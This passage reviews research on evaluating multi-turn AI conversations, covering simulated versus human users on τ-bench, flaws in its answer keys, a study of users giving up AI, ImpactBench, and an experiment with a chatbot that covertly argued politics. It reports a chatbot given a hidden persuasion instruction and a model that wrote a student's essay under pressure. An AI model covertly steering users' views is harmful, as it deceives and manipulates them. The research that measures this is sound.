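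Reducing the randomness of the model's replies helped much less when instructions were split. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 on whole instructions, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 on split ones. A small difference in an early reply can still change the rest of the conversation. In the conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) add that warning the model to expect incomplete information raised scores by only 1%. Hua and colleagues had more success telling models to ask questions first, but they measured how the models began their replies, not whether the models solved a task.

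The study's best advice for users is to start a new conversation. They can first ask the chatbot to summarise everything they have told it, then paste the summary into the new conversation.

### Reruns on newer models

The drop persists in models from 2026. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models in February 2026, and the average loss was 33% instead of 39%. These models included GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, according to Provenance Brief's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026). Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python. The original paper won an award at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) report that the committee discussed the fact that the paper's models were dated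 but still considered its conclusions relevant.

The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. The Decoder describes the new loss as the difference from giving all the pieces in one message, whereas the original 39% was the difference from the whole instruction. Measured the new way, the original loss would have been about 36%.

A separate group, Liu, Zhu and colleagues, ran the same simulation on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a collection of benchmark results, lists matching scores from that month. When instructions were split across turns, GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.9 to 53.6, close to the original result, and DeepSeek fell from 94.7 to 60.8. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 on whole instructions but ranks below GPT-4o-mini, a much older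 and smaller model, on split ones.

Liu and colleagues dispute the explanation. They argue that an early guess is a sensible strategy, since developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. In their view, the failure lies between the user and the model. They separate two steps:

P(right answer | conversation) = Σ P(right answer | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

A request can have several possible meanings. A model can be excellent at carrying out a clear request and still fail because it misjudges which meaning the user intends. The paper concludes that larger models and better training can't solve this problem, because users leave out information that the model needs.

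That conclusion doesn't fit this experiment. By the last turn the simulated user has revealed everything, and models do well when they get the same pieces in one message. Liu and colleagues' own remedy is also evidence against the conclusion. They added a second model that rewrites the conversation as one clear instruction, using lessons from earlier failures and successes, and DeepSeek's score rose to 81.9. For the rewriting to work, the information must have been in the conversation.

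Training also seems to help. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewarded models for withholding an answer as well as for answering correctly. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, to wait during the early turns and then answer as they would have if given the complete instruction. It calls the weakness "largely closeable", though its test sets had only about 100 instructions per task.

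### What a simulated user leaves open

All of these results come from simulated users, so they show a weakness of models but not how much it harms real users. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their experiment a "controlled underspecification stress test". The training studies have the same limitation. *MAIGO* (2026), for example, trained models to handle split instructions and tested them with the same simulated roles, so its results can't show how the training would work with people.

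Laban and colleagues believe that losses are larger with real users. Their simulated user always reveals every necessary fact, while real users may leave one out, as the Oxford participants showed, or may change their minds or give up. The scoring is also generous, since a model gets credit for its best answer in the conversation. A real user who received several different answers would have to work out which one was right.

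But real users can also correct the model. Someone who knows that Jay's snowballs melt can reject the answer of 3 hours and explain why. The simulated user normally just supplied the next piece of the instructions, which a model could take as a sign that its earlier answer was acceptable.

Real users can also put most of a request in their first message. Laban and colleagues split 31 longer instructions into two to eight pieces to test whether the number of pieces matters. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 when it got the whole instruction at once, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. The researchers emphasise that two pieces are enough to make the model less reliable. This is true of these unusually complex instructions, but the figures also suggest that fewer pieces are better.

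ChatBench gives a rough idea of the difference real people make. On elementary maths, people using GPT-4o scored only 7 points below the model alone, whereas splitting similar problems over several turns lowered GPT-4o's score by 26 points in Laban and colleagues' simulation. But ChatBench was an easy case, because participants had the whole question in front of them and most could have solved it themselves. The drop might be larger for people who work out what they want during the conversation. None of these studies measured that directly, which would require randomly assigning people to give their request all at once or gradually.

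### Rating each reply or the whole conversation

If an early guess can spoil a later answer, testers need to decide whether to rate single replies or whole conversations. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared the two using chatbots that preceded ChatGPT. Crowd workers played a given character and chatted with a bot for six turns each. In one method, they saw replies from two bots at every turn and chose the better one. In another, workers read two finished conversations and chose the better bot. In the remaining methods, each worker saw only one bot and rated either its replies during the chat or the whole chat at the end.

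The researchers compared BlenderBot 3B, which they expected to win, with three other bots. The table shows how often workers said they would prefer it for a long conversation.

| Opponent | Choice at every turn | Choice between whole conversations | One bot, rated at every turn | One bot, rated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot with no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
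| Version without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No method was best at detecting every difference. During a chat, people more easily noticed replies that made no sense in context, and they more easily noticed differences in length when comparing two whole conversations side by side. The turn-by-turn figures look somewhat better than they should, because Smith and colleagues counted which bot won more turns in each conversation and left out the opening turns. Counting every choice after the first turn gives 82% instead of 93% against the untrained version, which is still the highest figure in that row.

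Workers' ratings of the later replies predicted their final rating of the conversation better than their ratings of the earlier replies did, possibly because they remembered the later ones more clearly. A chatbot that confuses someone for four turns and then recovers could therefore get a higher final rating than one that does the reverse.

Because workers chose between replies at every turn, the preferred reply became part of the conversation and the other was discarded. A bot therefore seldom had to continue from its own bad reply, which is where Laban and colleagues later found that models fail. Rating each reply on its own could also miss this failure. "3 hours" is a fair answer to the first four pieces of the snowball problem, and a rater might prefer it to a question. The answer does harm only when the model fails to revise it later.

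### Two programming helpers

Ding and Tan (2026) argue in *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* that correctness scores miss qualities that emerge over several turns. In their example, a beginner asks why a piece of code plays no sound, and two helpers give correct answers. Helper A explains that the problem may be how the program refers to the audio variable, and that variables must stay consistent. Helper B suggests checking that the name inside the command `fitMedia()` matches the variable the beginner created earlier.

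Then the beginner writes, "I do not understand how to fix it." Helper A says again, in different words, that consistency is important. Helper B breaks the task into steps: find the line that creates the variable, then compare the two names letter by letter. Only B has responded to the beginner's difficulty, but Ding and Tan say that a model judge may rate both helpers as generally correct.

They invented the conversation to illustrate their position and did not test a judge or learners. The example is also weaker than it seems, because B's first reply is already more concrete. A judge with a criterion such as "tells the beginner what to check" could have preferred B without seeing the second turn. The second turn adds evidence about repair, meaning how a model responds when its first explanation fails. Helper A could have given a simpler explanation there, and no score for its first reply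 would have predicted that.

A single reply can therefore show some aspects of quality, such as whether the facts are right, whether the advice is concrete enough to follow and whether a beginner could understand the wording. It can also show whether a model asks for a missing fact or guesses, as the first replies in Hua and colleagues' study did. Testers need further turns to see whether the model asks the right follow-up questions and uses the answers. Repair and consistency also need at least two turns by definition, where consistency includes keeping to an instruction from the start of the conversation and not contradicting an earlier reply.

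Testers can sometimes measure these qualities without a live user by storing the beginning of a conversation and scoring only the next reply. For example, they can give every model helper A's failed explanation and the beginner's complaint. This is cheap and gives all the models the same problem, but it tests recovery from somebody else's mistake. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels 1,661 points in 423 conversations according to whether the user has given enough information for an answer, and examines models both with and without their own earlier replies in view.

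Benchmarks for these qualities still have the usual problems with labels and judges. MultiChallenge tests whether models retain instructions, remember relevant details, stay consistent and edit a text reliably over several turns. In *MultiChallenge Update* (March 2026), Gupta and Siegel reported that they had revised about 54 of its tasks to make them less ambiguous and replaced the model judge with one that agreed better with people.

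## Simulated customers compared with real ones on τ-bench

τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") scores the actions a model takes during a multi-turn conversation, whereas most tests of such conversations score the model's writing. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench in June 2024. An agent is a model that can act through software tools. In τ-bench, the agent works for an imaginary shop or airline, and another model plays the customer.

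### How τ-bench works

In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky keyboard that is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. Only the simulated customer's instructions include these preferences. The agent has a written policy and tools for searching and changing a database of orders and products. It has to find out what the customer wants, check the stock and make the exchange.

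When the conversation ends, a program gives a pass or a fail:

pass = 1 if the final database matches the stored outcome and the agent's replies contain all the required information; otherwise 0

The required information might be the size of a refund. The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

Simulated customers let a developer run all 165 tasks after every change to an agent without recruiting anyone. Every agent gets customers with the same instructions, and mistakes such as cancelling the wrong flight don't harm real customers. *T1-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark with the same basic design, uses simulated customers so that it can run without people and give reproducible results. The results are repeatable only on average, though, because the replies of both the agent and the simulated customer vary by chance.

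The main objection to simulated customers is that an agent may succeed or fail for different reasons when the customer is a person. Simulated patients did much better than people in the Oxford trial, and ChatBench's simulated user needed training on real conversations before it made the kinds of mistakes people make.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this objection on all 165 tasks. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific to play the customers, three people per task, and had 31 models play the same parts. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

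The researchers compared how people and simulators behaved in four ways:

- **Communication style** covers the length of messages, politeness and repetition.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the customer reveals in the first messages, and how many details such as order numbers each message contains.
- **Clarification** covers questions, expressions of doubt and objections such as "are you sure?"
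- **Error reaction** covers frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

A program counted words and patterns to produce a figure for each behaviour. If M is the simulator's figure and H is the people's, the match is

match = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, giving a match score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, giving a match score of 7. The formula compares averages, so a simulator could score well even if it behaved the same way in every conversation and people varied widely.

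The word counts are a crude measure, especially for reactions to the agent's errors, because the program counted expressions of frustration anywhere in a conversation without checking that the agent had just made a mistake.

### Expected calibration error

A simulator could sound nothing like a customer and still give the right success rate. To measure success separately, Zhou and colleagues used a version of expected calibration error that Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had adapted from work on models' confidence. It groups tasks by difficulty and averages the gaps between simulated and human results:

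ECE = Σ wᵢ × |sᵢ − hᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate with simulated customers in group i, hᵢ is its success rate with people, and wᵢ is the group's share of the total. Suppose the results were:

| Tasks | Share | Success with simulator | Success with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 25% | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| Moderate | 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Easy | 25% | 90% | 85% | 5 |

The ECE averages the sizes of the errors regardless of their direction, giving 0.25 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 5, or 10 points. The overall success rates, 57.5% and 55%, differ by only 2.5 points because the error on hard tasks partly cancels the others.

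Chance differences also raise ECE, because every gap counts as positive. Zhou and colleagues found an ECE of 8.1 points even when comparing groups of people with one another, so a good simulator could not be expected to reach zero.

### The User-Sim Index

After each conversation, participants completed a survey on whether the agent had done the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. Models rated the conversations on the same scales. The User-Sim Index is the average of the four behavioural scores, 100 minus the ECE, and a score for how closely the model's ratings matched people's.

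| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator | People compared with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information pattern | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Error reaction | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Task outcomes (100 − ECE) | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The people's survey score looks too high. It implies that strangers' ratings differed by about a tenth of a step on a five-point scale, which is plausible for group averages but not for individual ratings. If the researchers used averages for people but individual tasks for models, the comparison was unfair to the models. But leaving the survey out narrows the overall gap only from 16.7 points to 15.4.

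More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

### Customers who are too easy to help

One task asks the customer to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number, the human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

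GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", in which simulated customers supply what the agent needs and rarely resist when it goes wrong. This cooperation plausibly explains the higher scores, but they did not vary it separately to test that. The agent did worse with the four specially trained simulators than with people, apparently because those simulators had trouble following their instructions; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

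A simulator can also produce the right success rate without behaving much like a person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an ECE of 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, although its style score was only 26.4 and its index was 60.3. A tester who only wants to know how often an agent succeeds might do better with Claude than with DeepSeek. But the best of 31 simulators on any one measure is partly lucky, so the tester would have to check this with new people.

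Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, express doubt and get frustrated. On 50 tasks, this brought its politeness closer to people's. But the share of its messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its ECE worsened from 18 points to 29. A better prompt might still work, but this result shows that making one behaviour more realistic can make the success rate less accurate.

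### Kind ratings and a weak pass mark

GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations much more generously than participants did. It overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the scale and overall performance by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. A company using such ratings to predict whether customers will return would probably be too optimistic.

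The automatic pass-or-fail score also agreed poorly with participants' judgments. Participants said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures. They said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those scored as passes. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were nearly the same for passed and failed conversations.

When a participant disagrees with τ-bench's score, the score isn't necessarily wrong. A customer can't see the database, so they might report success after the agent charged the wrong card. An agent can also pass by correctly refusing a request, which leaves the customer without what they asked for. Participants could choose an answer saying that policy had prevented the task and the agent had explained this clearly, and τ-bench passed 81% of those conversations.

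Zhou and colleagues call the pass mark "orthogonal" (unrelated) to perceived quality. This is slightly too strong for participants' judgments of success. Their association with the pass mark was weak, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1, but unlikely to be chance in 495 conversations. A company would want both measures, because it cares about the contents of its database as well as the customer's opinion.

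### Participants in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues' study came out two months earlier, in January 2026. It used GPT-4o as the agent and looked more closely at differences between people. The researchers first ran all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate over three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
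| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could therefore mistake a nine-point difference caused by the simulator for progress in the agent. The researchers note that Sonnet 4.5's training data may have included the tasks, which would give it an advantage unrelated to how it plays a customer.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and gave each person four of 18 selected retail tasks. Most groups had about 40 people. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% with simulated customers.

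| US participants | Success rate | ECE, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |

The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, with success rates of 52.1% and 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates among younger adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

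The study can't show that dialect itself caused the gap, because all the Standard American English speakers it recruited were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black. Participants also reported how they usually speak, which may differ from how they type to a shop. But the result is a good reason not to rely on one overall success rate, since a simulator's rate could match the average of these groups exactly without revealing the 11-point difference between them.

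The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. In the conversations with people, they blamed the agent alone for 24.5% of the failures and the customer alone for 62.2%. With simulated customers, the figures were 48.9% and 40.0%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few cases in which the customer misunderstood or left something out.

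Some of those human errors may occur because participants are playing a role. In one task, they play a customer who has just won the lottery and wants the most expensive version of everything they ordered, except that the shoes must stay the same size. A participant who forgets about the shoes fails the task, but a real customer is unlikely to forget their own shoe size. Success may therefore be lower with paid participants than with real customers, but neither study observed anyone with a real order.

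### Chance in the difficulty levels

Zhou and colleagues mostly found that simulated customers made the agent look too successful. Seshadri and colleagues found that tests with simulated customers overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Their way of sorting the tasks probably explains part of this pattern.

The researchers ran each retail task five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and chose three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on the tasks it had never passed with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on those it had passed three times out of five.

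Five runs are too few to measure difficulty well. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five attempts. Tasks chosen for an extreme result therefore tend to give a less extreme one when rerun, even with the same simulated customer, an effect called regression to the mean.

Its size depends on how difficult the tasks really are. If all long-run success rates from 0 to 100% are equally common, the expected rate for a task that passed k of five runs is

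(k + 1) / 7

| Passes in five runs | Recorded success | Expected success in new simulated runs | Success with US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, chance explains almost half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, but only about 3 of the 21 points on the moderate ones. The agent passed about 68% of all retail tasks in simulation, so high success rates are probably more common than low ones. In that case, chance would explain slightly more of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, but the overestimate on moderate tasks would remain. Chance would also lower the expected rate on tasks the agent passed in all five runs to about 86%, so it may exaggerate the overestimates the researchers found on easy tasks in other countries.

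Another of the study's experiments illustrates how unstable the levels are. When the researchers told the simulated customer to be less polite and reran the tasks, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level. Under the same assumption about difficulty, about 11 would be expected to move by chance even with the same prompt, though the researchers took the result as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt.

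Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all 31 simulators. The two studies also used different agents, tasks and participants, so their figures needn't match. In both, success tended to be higher with simulated customers, but Zhou and colleagues' evidence for this is stronger. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the overall difference between simulated customers and US participants was only about 5 points, and the success rate with simulated customers ranged from 46.7% to 55.6% depending on the simulator's prompt.

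### Faulty tasks and later versions

Both studies used the original τ-bench, which had serious faults of its own. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. In some tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that never replies gets the same result as one that checks the ticket and explains the refusal.

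Other tasks had wrong or incomplete answer keys. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimated that such errors limited scores to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail ones. In one airline task, the answer key included a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The instructions were also too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail ones. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and the key accepted only one.

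Cuadron and colleagues, who work at Amazon, corrected the tasks and tested three models again.

| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. The researchers corrected the answer keys and also gave the simulated customers more detailed instructions, so the corrections account for only part of the gain. The added detail makes the scoring fairer, but it may make the simulated customers even less like real people, who often don't say which card they mean. A benchmark could instead keep the vague request and accept either card, or have the customer name the card only when the agent asks.

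Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton now bases its main results on the other 26.

People and simulators had the same tasks, but the faults in those tasks still complicate the comparison. A simulator and a person may interpret a vague instruction differently. If a participant gives up on an impossible request, the agent can pass because the database stays unchanged. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the faults may affect their exact scores.

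Sierra accepted many of the corrections. Its *𝜏³-Bench* announcement credits Amazon's audit and contributions from Anthropic, among others, for fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, dates the release to 18 March 2026. The release also added spoken conversations in which the simulated customer can have an accent, interrupt the agent or call from a noisy café. The best voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% in the more realistic conditions. These customers are harder to serve, but the announcement does not compare them with real callers, so the lower scores do not show that they behave more like humans. Success on the new banking tasks still depends on the final state of the database.

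The telecom tasks, which Sierra introduced in 2025 with the second version, seem to have fewer problems. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major problems and five minor ones in 114 tasks. But checking tasks can miss faults in the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (September 2026) reported that the second version's tool for adding mobile data didn't enforce a rule that the phone line must be active, and that cancelling a flight didn't release the seats. Such a fault changes a score only if a task depends on the missing step.

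### Uses that survive the comparison

Simulated customers are well suited to finding an agent's faults before a study with people. If the agent cancels the wrong booking for a polite customer who supplied every detail, the developer can fix the problem without recruiting anyone. Someone still has to read the failed conversations, because the simulated customer may be at fault. Seshadri and colleagues judged that it was in 40% of the failures they examined. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a vague or impatient customer might expose faults that the simulator never triggers.

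Simulators are also useful for checking whether a new version of an agent has broken something, as long as the simulator, its prompt and the tasks stay the same. They are the better choice for tests that could harm people, such as those where an agent might reveal private data or move real money.

It is less clear whether simulated customers can rank different agents. Each study used a single agent to compare people with simulators, so neither shows whether the two would rank agents the same way. If simulators raise every agent's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. But if simulated customers are never confused, an agent that is unusually good at helping confused customers would gain little from that skill. Zhou and colleagues suggest first using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check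 the ranking.

The evidence gives much less support for using simulators to estimate how often real customers will succeed, how satisfied they will be or whether an agent serves different groups equally well. Running several simulators can show how much a result depends on which model simulates the customer, but they may all be too cooperative, in which case their agreement would make the estimate look more certain but no more accurate.

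## Effects on users over weeks of use

A test with a simulated customer can't show whether people become lonelier or forget how to write an essay, because a simulated customer has no life outside the conversation. A tester can't always predict these changes by reading replies, either. For example, someone may ask a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning a relative. The recipe may be excellent, and a model judge would give the reply full marks, but if that person makes the same choice every day for a year, they may end up talking to their family less.

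### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, looked for effects of AI use by paying regular users to stop. Between May and July 2026, they studied 625 people in the US who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. The control group's day without AI was meant to reduce differences in expectations and dropout between the groups. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

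Participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. However, about four in five participants had used AI for social purposes at some point.

The researchers measured loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, an established questionnaire, before the break, four times during it and again two weeks afterwards. Other questions covered mood, well-being and social support, and short daily surveys asked about socialising and work. The effect during the two weeks is

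effect = (change in the fourteen-day group − change in the one-day group) / standard deviation at the start

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. If it is 10 points, and average loneliness falls from 45 to 43 in the fourteen-day group and from 45 to 44 in the one-day group, the effect is (−2 + 1) / 10 = −0.10, the same effect size Zhao and colleagues found.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
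|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness, two weeks later | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | Yes |
| Number of social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

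These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the fourteen-day group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time during the break and 55% of the time two weeks later. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The first estimate is also imprecise. Assuming a two-sided test, its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of about 0.01 to 0.19.

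Mood and general well-being did not clearly change. The paper's abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups could be due to chance, although the gap widened significantly as the days passed. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, while the time they usually spent on it each day made no difference.

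In the fourteen-day group's written comments at the end of the break, 7.7% of responses described asking people for help that the participant would otherwise have sought from AI. 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, which might also follow from giving up a game or a social network. About 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

### Doubts about the loneliness result

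Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own loneliness, so someone who guessed the study's purpose might have reported feeling less lonely. The lack of any clear effect on mood is some evidence that participants weren't generally trying to please the researchers. The follow-up does give reason to doubt the self-reports, because the fourteen-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the control group (−0.43), while the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. Those records exclude other assistants and participants who didn't share theirs, so the self-reports could still be accurate.

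The control group also lost more people. About 26% dropped out before the two weeks ended, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group, whose members could earn a bonus of $80 rather than $5.71. If the people who left the control group were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments can only use characteristics researchers have recorded.

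Giving up a tool is also different from never having used it. People who rely on ChatGPT at work must find a replacement when they lose it, perhaps by asking a colleague, while someone who never adopted it may already be in the habit of searching the web. The study admitted only people willing to stop using it for $40 a week. Its result therefore applies to a temporary break among willing users and doesn't show how lonely they would be if chatbots did not exist.

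Finally, the experiment compared using AI with not using it. A developer can't tell from the result which replies to change, or whether a different chatbot would have had a smaller effect. (OpenAI funded the participants' payments through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.)

### ImpactBench's simulated conversations

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) compares specific behaviours across many models. Its 809 measures are based on criteria from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks. Of these measures, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as encouraging social isolation.

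For each of 809 measures, a model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user for up to six turns and tried to make the tested model fail. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the conversation and decided whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models produced 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They differed most in how often they avoided the harmful behaviour, from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Results were worst in learning and skill development, where the models avoided the harmful behaviour 16.3% of the time.

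In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. A judge can tell from the transcript that the model did the student's work, but someone would have to test real students to find out whether they would have learned less.

To check the judge's verdicts, nineteen outside experts reviewed some of the conversations. The judge agreed with their majority verdict in 83.3% of cases, and kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. This is respectable, but only 36 conversations, covering four of the 809 measures, had several reviewers, so 83.3% appears to mean 30 out of 36. Even if those 36 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%. The experts also disagreed with each other, especially about whether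 a model had supported a learner's own reasoning. On that measure, two experts gave the same verdict only 44% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna was also one of the ten models tested, and it ranked second overall, behind the related GPT-5.6 Terra. The two may have behaved best, but self-preference could also have raised their scores.

Even a judge that agreed perfectly with experts would assess only what the model did, not how it affected users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that ImpactBench measures "behavioral proxies for human impact, not downstream outcomes themselves", and that passing a measure of support for users' autonomy doesn't show that users become more autonomous. They also warn against reading the failure rates as estimates of everyday behaviour, since the simulated users were trying to cause failures. The project's public website is easier to misread because it gives each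 model a letter grade for "Overall Impact", on a label designed to resemble the nutrition information on food.

ImpactBench is better suited to finding faults that a developer would want to fix regardless of their long-term effect. For example, a developer doesn't need a month-long trial to decide to correct a chatbot that tells a teenager to keep secrets from their parents. Simulation also avoids exposing a real teenager to the reply.

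### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A model's behaviour in a test can also poorly predict its effect on users because that behaviour seldom comes up in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

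For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the same chatbot without that instruction. During the final survey, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

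Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. For opinion on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, and the 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Participants used the covert chatbot for eight weeks but saw very little persuasion. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When basic income came up, the sentences about it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

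Rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The study also used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the covert chatbot did not persuade them more.

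The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In an earlier part of the study, people discussed social media with a chatbot that praised it, and the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations over three weeks. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 13 points would remain, still far more than 1.

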